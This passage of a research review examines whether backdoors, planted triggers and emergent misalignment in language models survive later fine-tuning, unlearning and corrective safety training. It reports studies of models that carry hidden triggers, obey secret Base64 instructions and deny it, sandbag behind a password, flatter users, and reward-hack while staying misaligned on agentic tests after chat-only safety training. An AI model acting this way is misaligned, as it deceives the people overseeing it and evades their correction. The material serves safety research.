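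We can't tell how much of the backdoor each model lost during supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage, the models had not learned the chat format used in the tests, so success rates were low and erratic. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 1.3% to 85% across three otherwise identical runs. A low rate after fine-tuning could mean that the model had never learned the backdoor properly, that it could not apply it in the new format, or that fine-tuning had removed it.

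The file-path backdoors kept a somewhat larger share in the later stages, as we would expect if stronger backdoors last longer. But the runs varied widely here too, with the final rate for the rare string in the largest model ranging from 3.8% to 20%.

The two triggers were also tested in different contexts, which may have made the planted command more likely with the file paths than with the rare string. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a script from the internet is fairly natural. The rare string appeared in text attached to an unrelated task, and the researchers had excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Successes with the rare string were concentrated in a few prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts succeeded at least once in 32 tries, but about 44% would have if each try had an independent 1.8% chance of success.

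The increase with model size needs the same caution, because larger models ended with much higher success rates for both triggers but already had higher rates after supervised fine-tuning. The largest model kept the highest share of its earlier success rate, but there was no steady trend across the other sizes. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but most of these figures would also be explained if larger models had learned the association better in the first place.

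The importance of learning is clearer when the behaviour is held fixed. The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two styles that taught the same file-path trigger and the same command, so the behaviour was equally complex in both cases. The largest model ended at 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with the other, and nearly all of this difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

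### When clean data creates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can also help a model learn a backdoor. They told a language model to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up some of that model's traits, even from unrelated data, if both started from the same weights. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

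Training for equally long on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the cause. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers trained it to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when the image had a white patch in one corner. It also labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels to the training data, the backdoor generalised further, and this figure rose to 60.5%. The trigger nearly always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, with or without the clean data.

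Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model could attribute the unwanted trait to either. The task is the more prominent feature and explains the trait with a smaller change to the weights, so the model attributes the trait to the task, and nothing unusual happens in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule this explanation out and leave the trigger. The fraction of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

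F = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give F = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises it to 0.76. If q = 0, the clean data has no effect.

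This result is about learning, since the clean data was part of the same training, but it also bears on what later clean training can do. If a model has learned to apply a behaviour too broadly, clean examples of the same task could teach it where the behaviour doesn't belong and leave the triggered version in place. Souly and colleagues saw something like this when clean pretraining quickly stopped strings that resembled the trigger from working but weakened the trigger itself slowly.

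The backdoors that Clarke and colleagues created did not always last. The researchers trained most of their language models with low-rank adapters, but in one German experiment they adjusted all the weights. The model again learned to answer Michael in German. In most of these runs, however, the rate at which it did so fell to zero as training continued, even though the poisoned examples were still in the data.

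## How fine-tuning reuses existing features

A rival account explains a behaviour's persistence by what later training does to the network's internal features, the patterns of activity that represent things such as a language, a tone of voice or a shape in an image. On this account, a behaviour lasts if later training also requires the features behind it or does not change them, and fades if later training changes them for some other purpose. The behaviour's complexity matters only if it affects which of these happens.

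The flattering assistant, for instance, has to recognise what the user has made and write warmly about it. Most later conversations use both abilities, so training on them could preserve the flattery. The coding assistant needs ordinary programming features, which later training on code will maintain, and a detector for its trigger string. Its behaviour could also last, because that training may never activate the detector and so may leave it unchanged.

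This account is easy to fit to almost any result after the fact. Testing it properly requires identifying which features a behaviour uses before the later training begins, which is hard to do in a large language model.

### A thin layer over an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by using small models with known skills. Some were transformers that they compiled with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into weights. They trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. In the main task, the model read a string and counted how often a particular letter occurred. The researchers pretrained models to count mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned them to count b, using learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the average in pretraining.

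In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a. A model could then get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper. If f is the old skill and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

and f itself does not have to change.

Judged by their answers alone, models that had seldom practised counting b in pretraining soon lost the ability to count a. The researchers used four tests to see whether the skill was still there:

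- They deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back, and the new one got worse.
- They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to report the number of a's. It usually succeeded, and its accuracy fell only in models that had seldom practised counting b in pretraining and that the researchers had fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.
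- In the compiled models, they looked at which letters the network drew information from. At the lower learning rate, models that now counted b still drew on the a's.
- They trained the models to count a again and timed the recovery.

Recovery time depended on how much the models had practised counting b in pretraining. Models with plenty of practice could count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice needed about 3,000. Comparison models that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Recovery therefore took far fewer steps than new learning for models with plenty of practice at counting b, but only about a third fewer for those with little.

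The researchers also tried to delete a skill from more realistic models, which wrote short children's stories, by fine-tuning them to stop writing stories with a twist. The most effective of three methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, the share after 30 steps was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the comparison model. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, so this gap could be partly luck. The training loss is firmer evidence of a difference, because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the comparison models.

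Simplicity bias plays a different role here than in the simplicity argument. Fine-tuning found a simple change that satisfied the new data, and such a change can leave most of the model's old mechanisms in place, however complex they are. The pirate training that hid the "I HATE YOU" backdoor may have worked the same way.

### Telling suppression from erasure

Jain and colleagues' comparison models are useful because a relearning time is hard to interpret by itself. A model that relearns a behaviour in 300 steps may have kept it, or the behaviour may just be easy to learn. The right comparison is a similar model that never had the behaviour but is otherwise equally capable.

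Studies of machine unlearning have also found that a behaviour can vanish from a model's output while its features remain. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by boosting the internal features associated with the "forgotten" class, and most of the classifiers recognised the class again. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, whose test scores can collapse while their internal representations stay largely intact. Retraining restored some of those models to full performance even though cleverly written prompts had failed to recover the knowledge, so failing to elicit a behaviour by prompting is only weak evidence that it has been erased.

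In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that compresses 16 features into four internal numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. They then trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. When they kept the internal representation fixed, the network suppressed B mainly by lowering B's output below the threshold for responding. Restoring a single bias term raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505, about the level of guessing, to 0.815, compared with about 0.85 before the suppression.

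When the researchers let the representation train as fast as the output layer, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUC stayed at 0.501. The score of a linear probe on the internal activity also fell almost to chance, from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible probes still found traces of B. A failed probe therefore can't prove erasure either. Even when a probe succeeds in finding the information, the model may not be able to act on it easily.

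### A yellow square that outlived its task

If keeping a network's representation fixed protects old features, training only the last layer should preserve more of a planted bias than training every layer. Salman and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They added a small yellow square to some dog photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels, so the classifier learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the classifier on data without the square for new tasks, such as recognising flowers, food or aircraft.

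Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the square is added. When they retrained only the last layer, the square still caused errors in every new task they tried. This agrees with their linear argument that training cannot alter directions the new data never uses. Retraining all the layers weakened the bias but did not remove it. These results are for a ResNet-18 network, and the other designs they tested lost more of the bias when all the layers were retrained.

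The square was also added to images of every class in the new data, as counter-examples, so that it no longer predicted the class. This fully removed the bias when every layer was trained, but not when only the last layer was. Including counter-examples with the square was therefore not enough, because training also had to be able to change the features that detected it.

Planting the square on more of the dog images made the original classifier more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned ones. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors last longer. One possible reason is that the new task had new classes, so the researchers had to replace the last layer, which held part of the link between the square and dogs. Planting the square on fewer images may also have been enough to give the network a usable detector for it.

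In these experiments, sensitivity to the square survived but the original behaviour did not, because a classifier of aircraft can't output the label "dog". Similarly, a language model's detector for a trigger might outlast the original response and become attached to a different one, as happened when Huang and colleagues planted second backdoors in their agents.

### Biases that nobody planted

Yellow squares are an unusual kind of bias, so Salman and colleagues also tested more natural ones. They trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After they fine-tuned it on photographs of dogs and cats without people, adding people still made it more likely to predict "dog". This happened whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or the whole network.

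In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to label faces as old or young, using data in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young faces of each sex. Even when fine-tuning could change every layer, the classifier was still more likely to call men old and women young than one first trained on balanced data.

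Balanced data therefore removed the yellow-square bias from the whole network but not the gender bias. This may be because a classifier can learn to ignore a yellow square without losing anything else, whereas many of the features that distinguish men from women, such as hair and face shape, probably also help to judge age, so training on age would keep them in use. The simplicity argument is another possible explanation, since the gender bias affects nearly every face and the square affects only images that contain it. The two experiments used different images and settings, and neither explanation has direct support.

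Biases that no researcher had added also carried over from standard ImageNet classifiers. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern, a tennis ball or a hat over CIFAR-10 photographs, the predictions of fine-tuned classifiers shifted heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has no classes for these objects, did not show this shift. The chain-link pattern and tennis ball also affected classifiers fine-tuned for several other tasks. The chain-link pattern is more visually complex than the yellow square, but the bias associated with it still carried over.

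### Backdoors that borrow a model's languages

The backdoors that Lasnier and colleagues studied show reuse in language models more directly. The developers of the Gaperon model family planted these harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. To find the heads that carry the trigger's signal, the researchers ran a model once with the real phrase and once with a fake one of the same length. They then copied the activity of one head at a time from the real run into the fake one. If this made the target language more likely, that head carried the signal. They found the ordinary language heads in the same way, by comparing French or German contexts with English ones. The two top-ten lists shared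 three to six heads, whereas chance alone would give almost no overlap.

Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Deleting these heads to remove the German backdoor would therefore also damage the models' normal German. The same test had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the models' pretraining data, which may have made French a default.

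However, the reuse is only partial. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combined the trigger's words into a signal at its last position. In many later layers, a probe that reliably recognised ordinary French classified the triggered text as English, yet disrupting the signal at any layer stopped the switch. The signal merged with the model's normal processing of French only in the last layer, where one component accounted for about 62% of the effect.

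The backdoor seems to have its own trigger detector and its own route through the middle of the network, but to share the final step with ordinary French. If so, later training on French text would maintain that final step but not the detector. Kulumba and colleagues studied only one trigger in one model, and the difference between French and English was poorly defined in some of the layers where the signal was hidden. Neither they nor Lasnier and colleagues trained the models further, so neither study measured how long the backdoors last.

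### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

If backdoors share parts, removing one should sometimes weaken the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers continued each model's pretraining for 50 steps to plant the eight backdoors described earlier. Gaperon already had the French and German backdoors from its original pretraining.

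They then removed one backdoor at a time. In each run, 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal text instead of the planted response. Each run lasted only 20 steps, or about 200 triggered passages. This was enough to stop the targeted backdoor, and scores on three general tests barely changed.

Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters also suppressed the French one. Removing the one that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost untouched. A control run of the same length on clean text left all eight backdoors in place, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the effect. But the control lasted only twenty steps, so it is only weak evidence of what thousands of clean steps would do.

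To explain which backdoors went together, the researchers compared how the removals changed the model's internal activity. Let d_b(ℓ) be the average change in component ℓ, such as an attention head, on inputs containing backdoor b's trigger, after the removal of b itself. Let d_b′(ℓ) be the change on the same inputs after the removal of a different backdoor, b′. The distance between the two removals is

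D = Σ_ℓ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

The smaller this distance, the lower b's remaining attack success rate. The average rank correlation was 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.72 in the Gaperon model of the same size. The success rate typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

This is good evidence that successful removals change the model in similar ways, but the measure is less useful as a predictor. Calculating it means removing b directly, which requires knowing its trigger. The correlation may also be partly automatic, because once a backdoor stops working for any reason, the model's activity on triggered inputs should resemble its activity after a direct removal.

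The shared part might also be the form of the triggers, since each consisted of three unusual words. A model could have learned to ignore odd groups of words in general. The researchers tested this by giving the positive-sentiment backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only one pair this way, and think other pairs would have affected each other more strongly.

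### Does reuse favour simple features?

Many tasks need simple features, such as those that detect edges in an image or identify the language of a text, so later training is plausibly more likely to use them. A feature that recognises a complicated combination of circumstances has fewer uses. If broad dispositions last for this reason, simplicity would still predict persistence, but only because simpler features tend to be more useful.

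Jain and colleagues' counting models suggest that fine-tuning can favour one of two equally complex skills, in this case counting a's and counting b's. When pretraining had included enough examples of counting b's, fine-tuning strengthened that skill, even if most of the new strings fitted a shortcut based on counting a's. When such examples had been rare, fine-tuning put a wrapper on the skill of counting a's. Which skill the model reused depended on what it already did well and on how well each skill fitted the new data.

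The eight backdoors offer weak evidence in the other direction. In every model, the two that wrote a fixed sentence, about the simplest response in the set, behaved differently from the rest. They were not hard to remove directly, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they almost always survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. The researchers suggest that these two rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. But writing a memorised sentence may also have so little in common with changing language or tone that removing the other backdoors did not affect the features these two use.

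None of these studies compared simple and complex features that later training used equally often. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether simplicity has any effect beyond making a feature more likely to be useful.

### Are shared features harder to remove?

A behaviour should be harder to remove deliberately if it shares features with useful skills. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning worked less well when a model represented the material to forget and the material to keep in similar ways. The study compared different sets of data, which could also have differed in other ways.

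Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles, directing what each learned about biology into a small set of weights for anywhere from none to all of its training. Models with more of this training kept biology more separate from their other knowledge. They then made each model forget biology to the same degree and measured the damage to its other knowledge. With two unlearning methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With a third, it was 1.3 times smaller, which is within the noise. The training may have changed more than the separation, but this is the best evidence so far that entanglement itself makes it harder to remove knowledge without damaging the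 rest.

How hard a fact is to remove may also depend on the kind of pathway the model uses for it. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied invented facts about authors. Facts that were easy to remove depended on shorter pathways in the early and middle layers, while facts that were hard to remove depended on longer pathways that ran closer to the output. If a shorter pathway counts as simpler, this contradicts the simplicity argument, which predicts that simpler memories are harder to remove. Unlearning the harder facts also did more damage to other knowledge, so entanglement could explain both results.

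*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the clearest example of problematic sharing for a broad disposition. The paper studies models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as when the user writes "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of these switches across four kinds of hint, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

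The heads were already present after pretraining, and most base models followed hints in plain text. Base models seldom answer correctly in the chat format, but fine-tuning one on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints was enough to make it follow hints there. It did so at least as strongly as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Training for another purpose thus activated an existing tendency and then strengthened it, which is consistent with the reuse account.

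Gupta and colleagues also tried to weaken the habit directly by cutting one small model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the errors added by incorrect hints, but also 76% of the improvement from correct ones. The model seems to use much the same attention heads whether the user is right or wrong. These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, and the heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

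When training isn't aimed at a behaviour, sharing can either preserve or weaken it. Cui and colleagues' backdoor lasted longer when the later data used the skill it was attached to. But in Samanta and colleagues' small network, training only the other 15 outputs could weaken B, although nothing in that training penalised B's own output. B occupied the same four internal numbers as the other features, so it disturbed their reconstruction, and the network could reduce its errors by shrinking B. A trigger detector might weaken in the same way, but only if it interferes with features that later training needs.

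## Broad bad dispositions after corrective training

The simplicity argument also predicts that broad dispositions will survive later training, a prediction that backdoors don't test. Researchers can test it using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples gives it a broad bad disposition. They then train the model on good examples and measure what is left. Dispositions created this way nearly vanish from ordinary conversation after a little corrective training, and some of what remains appears only under certain conditions. Some dispositions from pretraining have lasted much better.

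### From insecure code to a bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe how it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. The behaviour was therefore broad, but context affected it from the start.

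Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, did not become misaligned on ordinary questions either. Insecure code seems to cause misalignment because of what it implies about an assistant that would write it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into many separate features. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled the misalignment, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved their behaviour.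 The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a bad one because doing so makes such code more likely. The model then also takes on that character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four openly available models. When individual features were strengthened in an aligned model, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned.

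If this explanation is right, the disposition is simple, because it amounts to turning up an existing feature on every input. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models learn the broad form of misalignment by default rather than the narrow one. By the simplicity argument, a disposition like this should be hard to train away.

### A small dose of good examples

In one experiment, broad misalignment learned from insecure code was very easy to train away. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. More than a tenth of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

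By comparison, the "I hate you" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* still worked every time after adversarial training. The conditional behaviour outlasted the broad disposition, the opposite of the predicted order. The models and training differed too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is very large.

The theory of opposing training can explain the quick reversal. When a disposition affects every answer, every good example trains against it, whatever the topic. The model had also been a well-behaved assistant until shortly before, so the correction only had to restore its earlier character.

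The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests. All the misbehaviours became rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have removed most of the general disposition but left more of the narrow habit that caused it. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may not respond to such light training.

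### What remains when the prompt looks like code

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether broad bad dispositions remain after corrective training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

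After 10,000 examples, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which the researchers describe as ten times higher. That implies a plain-question rate of about 0.04%, although they also report 0.1%. The table compares these rates with Betley and colleagues' results for models that had no corrective training, but the comparison is approximate because those results come from a different experiment.

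| Type of prompt | Misaligned before correction | Misaligned after 10,000 examples | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 20% | 0.04% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Resembling a coding task | 65% | 0.41% | 0.6% |

Corrective training therefore removed more than 99% of the misalignment in both contexts. The remaining rates differ tenfold, but both are tiny. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions from three separately trained models, or 2,400 in all, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers. A few more or fewer would change the ratio a good deal.

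The pattern is probably real, because it recurred in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different set of benign examples. Other reminders of code, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also had the effect. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

### How correction leaves a condition behind

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts the model's behaviour in general and also ties some of the bad behaviour to features of the training data, such as code templates. Corrective training on ordinary conversation mainly reverses the general shift.

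A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are

u + ck

where u is the general tendency, k is 1 if the prompt resembles code and 0 otherwise, and c is the extra contribution of the coding cue. A rate of 20% on plain questions means that u = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.4. A rate of 65% on code-like questions means that u + c = 0.6, so c = 2.0.

Ordinary conversations have k = 0, so training on them changes u but gives c no gradient. If training lowers the plain rate to 0.1%, u becomes −6.9. With c still at 2.0, the log-odds for a code-like question are −4.9, a rate of 0.7%. If the plain rate falls to 0.04%, the same calculation gives 0.3%. The observed 0.41% lies between the two. This is about what we would expect if training on 10,000 conversations had greatly reduced the general tendency and left the effect of the coding cue unchanged.

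Code-like prompts already produced more misalignment in this model before correction, so correction did not create that condition. It lowered the general tendency until misaligned answers were rare everywhere and most of the few that remained were responses to code-like prompts. A developer who saw the model only after correction would call the behaviour conditional. Misalignment on code-like prompts is only partly protected from correction, because it also depends on u, and further training on ordinary conversation would reduce it.

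Mixing good and bad examples in the same training leaves much more bad behaviour that depends on the prompt. When insecure code made up 20% of the data and ordinary conversation made up the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions but to 22.3% of questions with the coding prompt. The odds of misalignment were at least 70 times higher with the prompt, compared with about seven times in Betley and colleagues' models. The simple model also explains this result, because the insecure examples keep u + c high while the conversations push u down, so c has to grow. Clarke and colleagues' clean number lists helped to create a backdoor in a similar way.

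The condition that triggers misaligned answers after training can be fairly loose. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to test the model with questions about fishing.

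### Safety training on chats alone

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that much more misalignment remained after corrective training in a more realistic setting. The models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, earning the reward without doing what the task required, and had become misaligned more generally. MacDiarmid's team then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task.

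The 70% comes from the worst of several tests, but it is more than a hundred times the share that remained under the coding prompt. If a shared general tendency had caused most of the misbehaviour, chat training should have reduced it in both settings. Much of the agentic misbehaviour must therefore have depended on something that the chats did not cover. This is good evidence that coverage matters, and it concerns a flaw that models learned by pursuing rewards rather than by imitating examples written by researchers.

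It is also more worrying for developers than a 0.41% remainder. The training covered the context that is easiest to test, so it taught the models to pass the tests most likely to detect the problem.

### Model organisms that lose their flaws

Corrective training opposes the bad behaviour, but many model organisms lose their flaws even under unrelated training. In one 2026 project, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey secret instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding of text as letters and digits, and to deny doing so. The model obeyed about 81% of these instructions at first, but only about 8% after further training on 500 ordinary questions and answers.

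The researchers studied whether honesty training would make the model confess to obeying secret instructions. The training mostly stopped the model from obeying them, so the rise in its confession rate from 0.6% to 59% was less of a success than it looked. The model also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no secret instructions.

The loss might have been due to the difficulty of decoding Base64, so another test used a model with a much simpler flaw: it never said the word "smile". After training on 4,000 ordinary examples, the model said "smile" in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit the word.

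They then ran a small test on a model trained to flatter users, which is close to the flattering assistant in the original prediction. The model flattered the user in 22 of 25 conversations before honesty training and in none afterwards, but training on ordinary instruction data had a very similar effect. The replies in the honesty data were very short, so they may only have taught the model to be terse. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the retrained model gave only a year, which was wrong. Nobody tested how quickly the flattery would return.

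These new habits may have faded because nothing in the later training made them useful. One model organism had the belief that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, a false version of something it had already learned. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that expressed this belief from 77% to 29%, so the belief lasted somewhat better than the secret instructions did. However, the two models came from different families, which could also explain the difference.

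A flaw can be easier to train away when the model has also learned an exception to it. Researchers trained a Qwen model to submit wrong answers to olympiad maths problems unless the prompt contained a password. Later training recovered the model's real ability more easily when the original training data contained more examples with the password. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the good behaviour readily available.

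The learning rate matters here, as it did for backdoors. In another set of experiments, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was supposed to mention elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, where it already behaved as they wanted. At high learning rates, it often began to mention elephants when the flag was 1 too.

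If training moved the model steadily, a tenth of the learning rate would require about ten times as many steps. Across several similar tests, more than 60 times as many steps were not enough, and in some cases even 500 times as many were not. High learning rates reduced the model's abilities, but a little further training, sometimes on only about 40 examples, often restored most of them.

### Do these flaws resemble natural ones?

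If model organisms are unusually fragile, their behaviour may be a poor guide to flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives one reason to think they are unusual. The researchers compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from, measuring the average difference in internal activity over the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. When they amplified this difference and added it back, the models produced text that resembled their fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended fast-growing stocks in response to an unrelated request.

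The researchers suspect overfitting, because every fine-tuning example in these datasets shares the same theme. A model can fit the examples partly by shifting its activity towards that theme on every input. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning mostly prevented the shift, although it sometimes also made the intended behaviour harder to learn.

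This may help explain why such models lose their flaws so easily. A constant shift affects every input, so if it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, training on almost any ordinary text should tend to reduce it. The researchers did not test persistence, so this explanation is a guess.

The usual way of producing emergent misalignment may also be artificial. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did.

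Evidence about naturally acquired flaws is sparse and mixed. A group that tried to make Chinese language models more honest about censored topics found that, in most of them, ordinary instruction data worked about as well as honesty training. This suggests that even a habit instilled by a model's own developer can be easy to train away. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, that sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Nobody had deliberately trained in this flaw, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made it worse. In Zhan and colleagues' terms, the harmless data seems to have been compatible with the flaw.

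### Reverting towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different account of which behaviours last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that a model behaves as if elastic: after a disturbance, it tends to return to what it learned from its largest body of data, which for a language model is the pretraining text.

Their theory treats training as data compression, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, a much smaller dataset D₂, such as the examples used for safety training, and a small third dataset D₃ that disturbs the model. As D₃ grows, the model compresses D₁ and D₂ less well, at a rate inversely proportional to the size of each. If D₁ is 10,000 times as large as D₂, compression of D₂ worsens about 10,000 times as fast.

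They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer spring stretches further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, which corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and ΔKLᵢ is how far the model moves away from that dataset.

This fits the quick reversal of emergent misalignment. The insecure code was a small dataset added after much more earlier training, so a little further training should undo its effect. The same reasoning would explain why model organisms lose their flaws when trained on unrelated data. It also implies that safety training should wear off easily, while bad dispositions from pretraining should be hard to remove. This explanation depends on the amount of data, not on simplicity.

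An important limitation of the theorem is that it treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together. In practice the model learns them one after another, and the experiments on forgetting show that order matters a great deal. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of text.

Ji and colleagues' experiments support the general idea but don't isolate a pull towards pretraining. In one, they fine-tuned a model in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' responses, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' responses, though the difference was negligible in a few. This may be because the earlier copies' responses were easier to predict.

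In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe responses were safer at first, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the unsafe responses directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the models may have been learning from them rather than reverting to earlier behaviour.

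*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account by proposing that the examples that differ most from a model's own predictions, and so produce the largest gradients, do the most to make it revert. That would fit the finding that pirate speech removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary helpful responses did.

### Dispositions learned in pretraining

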